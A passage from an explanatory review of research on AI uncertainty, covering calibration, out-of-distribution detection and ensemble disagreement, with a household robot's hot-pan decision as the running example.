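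Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the point at which the information gets lost. They compared the model's strongest tendency to start an answer with its strongest tendency to start a phrase like "I don't know". If z_c is the raw score of the best first token for answering, and z_a the score of the best first token for declining, the margin for question x is

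Δ(x) = z_c(x) − z_a(x).

The model leans towards answering when the margin Δ is zero or more. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

The researchers tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the unanswerable questions had no known answer. Others came with a passage that did not contain the answer, or with one of the necessary documents removed. These are closer to the situation of a robot that has a photograph of a pan and needs its temperature. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, and it separated them from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 81%. But it was still high enough for the models to lean towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

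Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small set of components, typically about 5% of each model. Some of these, in the earlier layers, push the model increasingly towards answering, and the later ones that push it towards declining are often too weak to reverse the effect. A small classifier trained on the activity of these components made the decision to answer or decline 12.2 percentage points more accurate and reduced the number of answerable questions that the system wrongly declined. So some of the doubt that seems to be missing is present in the model but doesn't change its output, and engineers can recover part of it without new data about the world.

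This helps only where the input shows that something is missing. When someone asks for a date and the passage provided contains none, the gap is visible. The request "Bring me the pan" doesn't mention temperature, so those components may have no gap to respond to.

### Confidence stated in words

Many commercial models do not reveal their internal activity, and some do not give out token probabilities either. The simplest alternative is to ask the model how sure it is. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, did this with a range of vision-language models and measured the expected calibration error. This sorts the answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

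ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|,

where B_m is the set of answers in bin m, n is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the accuracy and the average confidence within the bin. A model that claims 90% confidence every time and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30.

Most of the models were overconfident, but not all to the same degree. These are some of the results on MathVision, a set of mathematical problems with diagrams:

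| Model | Right answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 56.0% | 0.111 |
| o1 | 51.0% | 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.0% | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 40.8% | 0.580 |

OpenAI's o3 was only five points more accurate than the earlier o1, but its calibration error was about a quarter as large. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to training in reasoning with images, though they did not test that factor separately, and the models are now old. Still, the gap suggests that broad pretraining does not make every model about equally overconfident.

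Most of the models were worse calibrated when the same information came as a picture instead of text, which is less encouraging for robots. On these matched problems, GPT-4.1's calibration error was 0.216 with images and 0.131 with text, but o3 was better calibrated with images.

Further training can also reduce calibration error. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained small vision-language models to give one confidence score for what they saw in the image and another for their reasoning. They combined the two scores using a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower score, so 0.9 for vision and 0.3 for reasoning give 0.45. To judge whether a description depended on the picture, they covered 80% of the image and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on 12,000 examples cut its average calibration error over thirteen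 benchmarks from 0.421 to 0.098.

The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, which rose from 52% to 76%, is more relevant to a robot that has to detect when it should stop. Before training, the model's stated confidence was hardly better than chance at picking out its own errors, and afterwards it was useful but far from reliable. Neither score covers facts that the picture doesn't show. A model can be rightly certain that it sees a pan, and reason correctly from that to picking it up, without taking those facts into account.

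It is also somewhat unclear what the improved confidence score responds to. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the 4-billion-parameter model from that study and the original model it came from. They replaced each model's description of the image with a different one and checked whether its confidence changed. Confidence stayed nearly the same in about 40% of cases for the original model and in 82% to 90% after calibration training. When they hid the whole chain of reasoning from the model, its confidence went up.

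They also searched the reasoning for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck", and compared the confidence just before and just after. The confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49% for the trained one, and it didn't generally fall. A planner could therefore write that the pan might be hot and still report the same confidence in picking it up. The models were small and most of the problems were mathematical, so larger planners may behave better. But an engineer who wants the robot to react to a written doubt would do better to check the text itself than to rely on the confidence reported after it.

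### Confidence about physical quantities

Few studies have looked at models' confidence in their answers to physics questions. In *NICE FACT*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked six open vision-language models to estimate numerical properties of moving objects, such as speed, in videos from the QuantiPhy benchmark. They inferred confidence from the probabilities the models gave to different numbers, rather than asking the models to state it.

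The researchers sorted the answers into three groups by how close they came to the true value, and the probability of the model's top answer was very low in all three. This counts against a simple version of the argument, in which pretraining leaves a model confident about everything physical. But a probability that is low for both good and bad answers doesn't help a robot decide when to stop. The models also gave almost no probability to values close to the true one. In one illustration, a model answers 6.9 and gives hardly any probability to 6.6, whereas a person who estimated a speed at 6.9 metres per second would consider 6.6 nearly as likely.

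The form of the question may partly explain the low probabilities. An open question about a number has a huge range of possible answers, and even a model with a good idea of the speed has to divide its probability among them. KnowNo has only five options, which leaves much less room for this. The same model might be very unsure how many newtons it takes to hold a glass but very sure that "pick up the glass" is the right option, and KnowNo measures only its confidence in the option. Models that turn images directly into movements have no such list of options, and the section on robot trials covers what their confidence tracks.

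Lan and colleagues also propose a correction that raises the confidence in an answer when neighbouring answers are also likely and lowers it when they are unlikely. The correction improved their calibration measures for all six models. A version for grip force might be worth trying, since a robot can usually tolerate a small error in force, but the study included no robot and no contact forces.

### How often models guess

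The strongest evidence that overconfidence is not a fixed result of pretraining comes from large commercial models. AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, lets models decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is calculated from the questions a model failed to answer correctly, as the share where it guessed instead of declining. In October and November 2026, the rates for leading models ranged from 4% to 59%.

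If two models each fail to answer 400 questions correctly, the one with a rate of 59% gives 236 wrong answers and the one with a rate of 4% gives 16. Leading models all have broad pretraining, so such pretraining alone cannot determine how often a model guesses. Later training is a likely cause of the differences. Ferrando and colleagues note that Gemma 2's developers added examples that encourage refusals because this made the model more factual. The models may also differ in what they learned in pretraining, and the questions left for a more knowledgeable model to guess at are harder, so the comparison can't show how much each factor contributes.

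A low rate doesn't show that a model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%, while the most accurate model answered 67% of the questions correctly. Similarly, a kitchen robot that asks about every pan is safe only until its owner gets tired of answering and switches the questions off.

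Each AA-Omniscience question also names the fact the model has to supply. A model with a low guessing rate would probably decline to give a pan's temperature from a photograph if asked. When the instruction is only to bring the pan, the model has to consider the temperature without being prompted, and AA-Omniscience doesn't measure whether it would.

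## How pretraining affects detectors that look for unfamiliar inputs

In the language-model studies, internal activity separated famous names from invented ones better than the models' answers did. Image recognition allows a fuller test of the same idea, because researchers can take a novelty signal from either a classifier's output or its internal embeddings, and can compare differently pretrained networks on the same pictures. In the experiments below, models classify photographs or answer questions about them. None of the experiments involved a robot, so any implications for robots are inferences.

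### Two detectors

Both detectors start from a pretrained network that turns an image x into an embedding z. The first detector uses the top class probability:

1. Developers leave the pretrained network unchanged and train one new layer on the task's own images. The layer learns a list of weights w_c and a constant b_c for each category c.
2. For a new image, the layer computes a raw score for each category and turns the scores into probabilities:

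   p(c | x) = exp(w_c · z + b_c) / Σ_j exp(w_j · z + b_j).

3. The software takes the largest probability and flags the image as unfamiliar if that number is below a threshold.

Suppose the categories are plate, bowl and cup, and a photograph of a plate gets raw scores of 6, 2 and 1. The probability for plate is then about 0.98. The three probabilities must add up to 1, so the classifier cannot output "none of these". A frisbee is round and flat, and the layer may separate plates from bowls and cups by those features alone, so a frisbee could also get 0.98 for plate.

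Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this is a basic flaw. A low top probability means that the classifier cannot decide between its categories, but it may easily assign an unfamiliar object to one of them. Familiar inputs can also lower its confidence. Some photographs in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures, show objects from several categories at once. Classifiers are less certain about these familiar pictures, and detectors of this type separated them from pictures of new categories with an AUROC of only about 60%. A crowded kitchen worktop might lower a planner's confidence for the same reason, even if the robot had handled everything on it before.

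The second detector measures the distance to the nearest neighbours in the task's own data:

1. The software stores the embedding of every training image for the task, scaled to length 1.
2. It scales the new image's embedding in the same way and finds the k-th closest stored embedding, z_k. With the k-th instead of the very closest, one odd training image can't decide the result.
3. The novelty score is the distance

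   d(x) = ‖z − z_k‖,

   and a large distance counts as unfamiliar.

For embeddings of length 1, the distance equals √(2 − 2s), where s is the cosine similarity. A similarity of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.45, and a similarity of 0.2 gives 1.26. The frisbee could be far from every stored plate if its embedding also reflects its plastic surface or the grass around it. The classification layer can ignore such details because they don't help distinguish plates from cups, but they still affect the distance.

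### Outside the task but inside the pretraining data

The hot pan is absent from the robot's own records but common on the internet. *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is the closest controlled test of this combination. It tests networks on images chosen to lie outside the task but resemble the pretraining data.

One task was CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck, and another was CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-30, a set of photographs from 30 ImageNet categories. The researchers removed categories that overlapped with the task. They used held-out photographs, so the networks pretrained on ImageNet had trained on other pictures from the same categories.

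They compared several networks with the ResNet-50 design. One had learned to predict ImageNet's labels, which is called supervised pretraining. Three others, BYOL, SwAV and MoCo v2, had trained on the same photographs without labels, which is called self-supervised pretraining. These methods mostly work by giving similar embeddings to altered copies of one picture. The fifth was CLIP, which had trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. In each case the researchers trained only a new last layer. These are the results for the top-probability detector:

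| Pretraining | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, low-resolution scenes (CIFAR-10 task) | AUROC, ImageNet-30 (CIFAR-10 task) | AUROC, ImageNet-30 (CIFAR-100 task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 90.7% | 90.3% | 95.8% | 80.0% |
| BYOL | 92.2% | 88.4% | 86.0% | 72.5% |
| SwAV | 91.9% | 86.5% | 81.1% | 71.7% |
| MoCo v2 | 90.4% | 87.6% | 69.4% | 49.2% |
| CLIP | 87.9% | – | 61.1% | – |

MoCo v2 was almost as accurate as the supervised network at the task, and nearly as good at detecting low-resolution scenes unlike its pretraining data. But it scored 26 points lower on the ImageNet-30 images, and with CIFAR-100 as the task it did no better than chance. A detector that uses the raw scores instead of the probabilities did worse still, with an AUROC of 34.9%. By that measure, the classifier was usually more confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones, so a robot relying on it would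 be more likely to stop and ask about the things it knew well.

Exposure in pretraining doesn't always suppress a novelty signal. The supervised network had trained on thousands of labeled pictures from the ImageNet-30 categories, but it still gave them lower confidence than images from the task. It also detected them better than it detected the low-resolution scenes. How pretraining arranges the embeddings therefore matters too.

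Miyai and colleagues suggest that supervised pretraining pushes pictures with the same label close together, so an outside category forms a tight cluster that probably lies away from the regions the new layer assigns to its own categories. In their account, self-supervised pretraining doesn't group pictures by label, and it spreads an outside category's pictures out so that some end up inside those regions. This explanation fits the scores, but they illustrated it with a drawing and did not measure where the boundaries fell.

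Many vision-language models process images with CLIP or a closely related network, so a planner's image network is more likely to resemble CLIP than the supervised ResNet-50. The low CLIP scores are therefore the most relevant ones for robots, at least for a detector of this design.

These results don't show that more web data makes the problem worse, however. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the researchers compared CLIP with OpenCLIP, a version of the same design pretrained on LAION-2B, which has about five times as much data. OpenCLIP detected the ImageNet-30 images better, with an AUROC of 73.5% against 68.0%, and led by 8 to 12 points on the other four unfamiliar sets. The two pretraining datasets differ in more than size, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of scale, but it counts against the idea that the signal fades as pretraining data grows.

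The amount of fine-tuning also matters. When the researchers updated every weight in the networks instead of only the last layer, MoCo v2's score on ImageNet-30 with CIFAR-10 as the task rose from 69.4% to 93.0%, only four points behind the supervised network. They attribute the gain to the network forgetting some of what it had learned about the outside categories. A vision-language-action model that forgot much of its web training might therefore have a better novelty signal. Brohan and colleagues mixed web data into RT-2's robot training, which could preserve the weak novelty signal along with the web knowledge. No one tested either possibility in these experiments.

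### What the nearest neighbours add

Miyai and colleagues then dropped the classification layer and measured nearest-neighbour distance in the pretrained embeddings. With the CIFAR tasks, detection of ImageNet-30 rose to nearly 100% for every network pretrained on ImageNet. The embeddings had already contained the difference, though the top probability had not reflected it.

The near-perfect scores partly reflect a quirk of the data. CIFAR pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels, and the researchers enlarged them to 224 by 224, which makes them blurry. ImageNet pictures are sharp. A detector could separate the two sets by blur alone, without registering anything about the objects. The other comparisons help to show how much this matters. Each cell gives the AUROC of the top-probability detector followed by that of nearest-neighbour distance:

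| Task and unfamiliar set | Supervised | MoCo v2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against ImageNet-30 (blurry against sharp) | 95.8% / 100.0% | 69.4% / 100.0% | 61.1% / 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 (both blurry) | 88.3% / 81.6% | 84.8% / 77.0% | – |
| Food-101 against ImageNet-30 (both sharp) | 93.6% / 99.9% | 68.7% / 99.8% | – |
| Caltech-101 against ImageNet-20 (both sharp) | 97.5% / 97.9% | 85.4% / 96.4% | 86.4% / 90.4% |

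When both sets were blurry, the top probability did better than distance instead. This suggests that blur accounts for some of the 100%. But the CIFAR-100 pictures were also less like the networks' pretraining data, which may have made their embeddings less informative.

Food-101's pictures are sharp, so blur can't explain that result, but plates of food are easy to tell from toasters and dragonflies. Caltech-101, which contains pictures of all sorts of objects, is the fairest comparison for a household robot. On that dataset, the distance method scored about 96% to 99% with the ImageNet networks, including some with the newer transformer design, and 90.4% with CLIP.

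These figures suggest that even after pretraining on familiar things, the embeddings contain enough information to detect that a picture is unlike the task's data, as long as the task's data serve as the reference set. A robot could store the embeddings of objects it has handled for this purpose, and a later section covers detectors fitted to robot data. But this distance only compares pictures, so it would miss that a pan is hot if the robot had previously lifted it cold.

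### Why earlier studies found that pretraining helps

Earlier studies usually found that pretraining improves detection. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, trained networks of the same design with and without pretraining on small versions of ImageNet pictures. With the top-probability detector, pretraining raised the AUROC, averaged over several unfamiliar datasets, from 69.4% to 83.1% when the task was CIFAR-100, from 91.5% to 94.5% for CIFAR-10, and from 71.8% to 73.9% for Tiny ImageNet. Calibration also improved, with one measure of calibration error on CIFAR-100 falling from 13.3% to 3.6%.

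Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan's *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reported a larger gain on a harder problem, with CIFAR-100 as the task and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set. A distance-based detector using a transformer pretrained on an even larger version of ImageNet raised the best AUROC from about 85% to 96%. The researchers scored about 96% when they tried the task themselves.

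*Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds on this work by applying pretraining to tasks in which some categories have far fewer examples than others, as is probably true of most robots' records.

The test conditions explain much of the apparent conflict:

| | Hendrycks and colleagues; Fort and colleagues | Miyai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
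| Weights updated for the task | All of them | Only the last layer, in the main tests |
| Pretraining | Mostly with labels | With labels, without labels, or with captions |
| Unfamiliar images | Noise, textures, scenes or low-resolution pictures | Sharp photographs like the pretraining data |
| Compared with | No pretraining, or the best earlier method | Other kinds of pretraining |

The earlier studies chose unfamiliar images that favoured pretraining. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded samples from the pretraining data from all their unfamiliar sets, so they didn't test inputs that are unfamiliar to the task but were seen in pretraining, as with the hot pan. Fort and colleagues' unfamiliar images were less distinct from the pretraining data than Miyai and colleagues suggest. The CIFAR-10 pictures looked different because they were blurry, but they showed categories such as dogs, birds and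 trucks, which are common in ImageNet. The network still detected them as unfamiliar, despite having seen many examples of those categories in pretraining.

One of Fort and colleagues' checks is also consistent with the later work. They compared two transformers that were about equally accurate on CIFAR-100, one pretrained with labels and one without. The top-probability detector scored 88.8% on the model pretrained with labels and 81.3% on the other.

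The last row of the table limits what we can conclude from Miyai and colleagues, who compared kinds of pretraining with each other but didn't include a network without any. CLIP's score of 61.1% is poor, but the experiment can't show that CLIP's pretraining lowered it, because a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 might also have done badly. We would need to compare CLIP with such a network to test the claim that novelty signals fall as familiarity with internet data rises.

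### The same model, read differently

CLIP's poor scores also depend on how the researchers used it. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) trained no new layers in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*. They turned each category name into a sentence such as "this is a photo of a cat", embedded it with CLIP's text network and measured its cosine similarity to the image's embedding. They then converted the similarities into probabilities and took the largest.

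This method separated sharp photographs in ten categories modelled on CIFAR-10 from iNaturalist pictures of plants and animals with an AUROC of 99.8%. Miyai and colleagues' CLIP classifier, with CIFAR-10 as its task, scored 68.7% on pictures from the same collection. The two tests used different CLIP image networks and pictures of different sharpness, so the method doesn't account for the whole gap. But both networks had the same web pretraining, so that pretraining didn't prevent good detection of unfamiliar images.

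The method gets worse as the list of categories grows. The average AUROC over four sets of unfamiliar inputs was 99.8% with ten categories, 94.5% with a hundred and 91.5% with a thousand. A home contains hundreds of kinds of objects, so the higher figures are too optimistic for a household robot.

CLIP detects unfamiliar inputs much better when it is given their names. Fort and colleagues gave it the names of the CIFAR-100 categories and got an AUROC of 69.5% at detecting CIFAR-10 images. When they added the CIFAR-10 names as a second list, the AUROC rose to 94.7%. The model's broad knowledge makes detection easier here because it can recognise the things on the second list. A robot's developers could similarly list objects it has never handled. The planner's familiarity with wine glasses would then help it spot one, but only if the developers had thought to list them.

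Larger models do not remove the remaining errors quickly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that more pretraining data and bigger networks reliably improve detection scores, since the networks learn more features that could tell new categories from old ones. To find the limit, they trained a simple classifier on embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones to train on. Even with embeddings from DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult pair of ImageNet sets. Actual detectors did worse, partly because they had no way to select the useful parts of the embedding. Keeping only the most useful parts raised the score of one distance-based detector by more than ten points on average, but those parts differed for each unfamiliar set.

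That difficulty would arise for a robot's detector in every new kitchen. An unusual tablecloth and an unfamiliar glass both change the embedding, and a plain distance measure combines both changes into one number.

### Unfamiliar views of familiar things

All these tests need a list of the task's categories, but a planner that accepts any instruction has none. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar is therefore "ill-defined" for vision-language models. These models work with open-ended concepts that shade into each other and combine freely, so nobody can list the categories they have learned. Most developers also keep their training data private, so outsiders can't check whether it included a rare object.

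Lin and colleagues replace "was this category in the training data?" with a question about how well the training is likely to have covered this appearance of it. An object in a picture counts as out-of-distribution if it meets at least one of two conditions:

- It is present but has little to do with the main subject of the picture.
- It has an unusual form, for example because it is damaged or distorted.

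They reason that captions mostly describe the main subject in its normal form, so a model sees few examples that link words to anything else. A saucepan half hidden on a shelf behind a birthday party might therefore be unfamiliar, even though one in the centre of a cookery photograph would be familiar.

The search for such cases used two image-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each object's name matched the picture. An object became a candidate if its name scored very low or if another name scored higher. Objects picked out by only one model went into the easier set, and those picked out by both went into the harder one. People then checked a sample. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, such as "Does this image contain a [class]?", about everyday photographs and street scenes. Random guessing gets 50%.

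| Model | Ordinary cases | Easier unfamiliar cases | Harder unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |

The categories are common, so these drops are hard to reconcile with the claim that foundation models have "seen everything". Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. It raised Gemini's accuracy on the harder cases to 73.5%, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell slightly on those cases and dropped to 78.1% on the ordinary ones.

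Some of the drop follows from how the researchers chose the questions. They picked objects that two image-text models had trouble matching to their names, and several of the tested models process images with a version of CLIP. Lin and colleagues tried other scoring models and found that accuracy changed by no more than about two points, but those models also matched images with text. The hard cases may be small or partly hidden objects that any viewer would find difficult. The tested models are also several generations old, so current ones may do considerably better.

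Even with those reservations, the benchmark weakens the first step of the argument in its broad form. A model trained on millions of internet pictures of saucepans can still be poorly prepared for a particular saucepan seen from a particular angle among other objects. Robots see many such views because nobody frames their camera images around a subject.

Lin and colleagues measured whether the models' answers were right but did not record any novelty signal, so their results don't show that a robot would notice an unfamiliar situation. The models may have been just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Their definition of familiarity also concerns only how a thing looks, so a wine glass standing upright in the middle of the picture would count as familiar even for a robot that had never held one.

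## Why models that share pretraining rarely disagree

A single model may treat a wine glass in plain view as familiar, but a robot's developers can also run several models on the same picture and measure how much their answers differ. Models from separate training runs should agree when the training data determine what the robot should do but may disagree when the data don't, so disagreement serves as a warning.

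### How disagreement becomes a number

For models that choose among options, a common score is mutual information. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, writes it for an ensemble of M models in a form equivalent to

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m),

where p_m is the list of probabilities from model m and p̄ is the average of those lists. H is entropy, which is higher the more evenly the probability is spread over the options. Suppose two planners choose between picking up a pan and checking first whether it is hot:

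| Planner 1 (pick up / check) | Planner 2 (pick up / check) | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 5% | 5% / 95% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 95% / 5% | 95% / 5% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The score is high only when the planners are individually confident and contradict each other. It is zero when both are equally uncertain, although a method like KnowNo would ask for help in that case. It is also zero when both favour picking up the pan, whether the pan is hot or cold.

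Researchers designed the disagreement score to isolate epistemic uncertainty, so it ignores doubt that all the models share. Kirsch treats the remaining uncertainty as noise that can't be reduced with the current inputs. For a robot with an ordinary camera, uncertainty about a pan's temperature is partly of this kind. Even in an ideal ensemble, all the models could estimate that 30% of pans with the same appearance are hot, and the score would be zero.

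Policies that output movements have no list of options to compare. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that turn random noise into a movement in ten small steps. At each step, the paper compares the corrections two policies would make to the same half-finished movement. Its disagreement score adds up the squared differences, giving later steps more weight.

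### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement can reveal only part of what a group of models gets wrong. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, separate the two parts using the models' loss, a penalty that grows when a model gives low probability to the text that actually comes next. If L̄ is the members' average loss, L(q) the loss of their pooled prediction and E the loss of a perfect predictor, then

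L̄ − E = [L̄ − L(q)] + [L(q) − E].

The left side is the average member's avoidable error. The first bracket is the improvement from pooling, called the visible part, or spread. The second is the error that remains after pooling, called the invisible part. If, for example, the loss were 1.0 for the average member, 0.9 for the pool and 0.3 for a perfect predictor, the avoidable error would be 0.7, of which only 0.1 would be visible.

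If the software pools the models by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities, it can measure how much they disagree without knowing the right answer. A robot can therefore use this measure while operating, but a unanimous mistake looks the same as a unanimous correct answer. If every planner learned from the same web pages that a pan is something to pick up, they will probably all agree to pick up a particular pan, even when that is a mistake.

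### Splitting late in training

Training a large model several times from scratch is expensive, so developers often train one model most of the way and then split it into several copies. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much this reduces disagreement between the models. They trained small language models that predict text one byte at a time, in six sizes up to 170 million parameters, and split each at four points in training. Each copy started with the parent's weights and trained on the same remaining text in a different order. They compared each pair of copies with models that had separate starting weights and separate data orders throughout.

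If the split comes after b units of training out of a total of T, the share of disagreement lost is roughly

lost share ≈ 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445.

For a split halfway through, 0.5^0.445 is about 0.735, and 0.857 × 0.735 gives a loss of 63%. With 10% of training left, b/T is 0.9 and the loss comes to 82%. The measured column below uses a second set of test text, on which the fitted curve was nearly the same:

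| Share of training before the split | Loss from the formula | Measured loss across six model sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | −4% to 10% |
| 2.5% | 17% | 3% to 17% |
| 12.5% | 34% | 28% to 34% |
| 50% | 63% | – |
| 62.5% | 70% | 62% to 75% |
| 90% | 82% | – |

The 82% is an extrapolation, since the latest split measured came at 62.5%. It may well be too low. Copies that never separate never disagree, so their loss of disagreement is 100%, but the formula gives only 86%.

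Many developers don't update all of a model's weights when they fine-tune it. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices. Pairs of LoRA models that split at the 62.5% point disagreed one-quarter to one-half as much as pairs in which all the weights continued to train. If a pair with all weights training retains about 30% of the original disagreement, a LoRA pair would retain roughly 8% to 15%.

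### Robots built from one backbone

Römer and colleagues build their robot ensembles by late splitting. They consider it too expensive to pretrain several policies, so they fine-tune one pretrained policy several times on the same data, in a different order each time. If fine-tuning made up a tenth of all training, the formula would predict about 82% less disagreement than among separately pretrained policies.

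Applying the formula to robot policies is an extrapolation, because Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted it to language models that continued training on the same kind of text, with a single parent model for each size. A robot policy is trained on new data to produce a new kind of output, which could make the copies disagree more. The largest of the six language models also kept 38% of its disagreement after the latest split, while the smaller ones kept 25% to 32%, so large models may lose less disagreement than the formula predicts.

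Disagreement also depends on the type of data. Separately trained language models disagreed more on music notation, chemical formulas, chess games and computer-checked proofs than on ordinary web text, sometimes several times as much. Robot demonstrations are at least as specialised as chess notation, so the models in a robot ensemble might disagree more to begin with. But a robot planner that answers in words about a frying pan uses much more ordinary data.

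In robot tests, shared pretraining didn't remove the signal from disagreement between policies. Römer and colleagues tested a robot arm on three tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and added unfamiliar background objects, including fruit and a pan. They scored failure detection by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, so guessing gets 50%. An ensemble of two policies reached 73%, and one of four reached 78%. Across these trials and two simulated benchmarks, the two-policy ensemble averaged 72%, eight points above the best alternative they tried. They did not test policies with separate pretraining, so these figures don't show how much better a more varied ensemble would do.

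Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, retested the two-policy score in simulation to find out what affects it. At the start, the policies had demonstrations for only three of ten household tasks and almost always failed the other seven. The correlation between low disagreement and success on a task was 0.75, averaged over this stage and a later one with more demonstrations. The number of demonstrations for each task correlated slightly more strongly with success, at 0.82. Keller and colleagues conclude that disagreement mainly reflects how well the demonstrations cover a task.

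The tasks involved ordinary household objects, which pretraining would have covered, but the score still depended on what the robot had practised. This is evidence against the silent-signal argument, at least for whole tasks. Within a task, the score was much weaker. It separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of only 55%, partly because the same starting position often led to success on one run and failure on the next.

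Keller and colleagues then deliberately changed the starting scene. The score detected an instruction translated into German with an AUROC of 99%, but an object moved by 10 centimetres with only 69%, and an object turned by 90 degrees with 59%. Translating the instruction may have made little difference to the task, whereas turning an object can change where the gripper has to go. Römer and colleagues warn that some scenes may "look simple" but still be hard because of complicated contact. A thin glass on an empty table could easily be such a scene.

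### Larger models disagree less

Disagreement also shrinks as models grow, even when they have separate training histories. In Delphi, one of the language model families Ravanbakhsh and colleagues examined, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces disagreement by about 37%. The avoidable error that disagreement does not reveal falls faster, by about 53%, so if disagreement revealed 20% of the avoidable error before the increase, it would reveal about 25% afterwards.

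The share of error that shows up as disagreement grew with model size in all six sets of fitted models, though how much it grew depends on an uncertain estimate of how well a perfect predictor could do. Larger models may therefore be better suited to ensembles than their low disagreement suggests. A robot gets the full benefit only if its developers can afford to pretrain each model separately.

Kirsch calls this shrinking disagreement epistemic uncertainty collapse and offers an explanation for it. Two opinion polls of ten people can give very different results, but two polls of ten thousand will nearly match, however much the people in each poll disagree. Similarly, as ensembles grow, their average predictions converge, so the disagreement between ensembles approaches zero.

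Kirsch suggests that a wide neural network may behave like such an ensemble internally, because it averages the activity of many units, though he accepts that other explanations could fit his results. He trained simple networks of different widths to recognise handwritten digits. Wider networks disagreed less, on both digits and pictures of clothing, while their accuracy stayed about the same.

Yet the wider networks were slightly better at telling digits from clothing. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can improve even when every score falls. A robot could still miss the difference if its engineers set its alarm threshold using a small model and kept it for a larger one, since few inputs might reach that threshold.

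### Getting disagreement back

Rewarding language models for disagreeing worked poorly as a remedy. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added such a reward to the training of copies that had split late, and disagreement rose by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7. But the added disagreement came largely from new errors, and the copies' individual predictions worsened by almost as much as the gain from pooling them, or slightly more.

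Kirsch looked for disagreement inside trained models by splitting large networks into smaller sub-models. This recovered some of the missing uncertainty, both in simple networks and in large image classifiers, which supports the idea that averaging can hide differences a model has already learned.

Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, vary how strongly a model uses what it learned in pretraining. They factor each of the model's weight matrices W as

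W = U Σ Vᵀ,

where U and V contain directions in the model's internal representation and Σ contains the strength of each direction. They freeze the directions and give every ensemble member its own strengths, which start with random changes of about 1% and then diverge during training. The members also have separate output layers. The whole ensemble typically adds about 1% or less to the model's parameters, whereas eight full copies would add 700%.

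This method reached an AUROC of 81.6% with CIFAR-100 as the task and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set. A single model reached 76.6%, an ensemble of four fully fine-tuned models reached 79.2%, and an ensemble built with LoRA reached 82.8%, the highest of the four. These scores use the top probability of the averaged prediction, so they don't measure how useful the disagreement was. Turkoglu and colleagues examined that separately and found that the members of their ensemble disagreed much less than the fully fine-tuned models did. But disagreement within their ensemble was 3.4 times as high on unfamiliar pictures as on familiar ones, compared with 3.2 times for the fully fine-tuned ensemble.

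The method depends on the pretrained directions being useful. Of the ensembles Turkoglu and colleagues compared, it did worst when they started from random weights and best when they started from the strongest pretrained network. Turkoglu and colleagues also note that the members can inherit biases from the pretrained model, since the members only rescale directions it already has. If those directions don't represent how a glass slips in a gripper, rescaling them is unlikely to make the members disagree about it. The experiments covered images and text but no robots.

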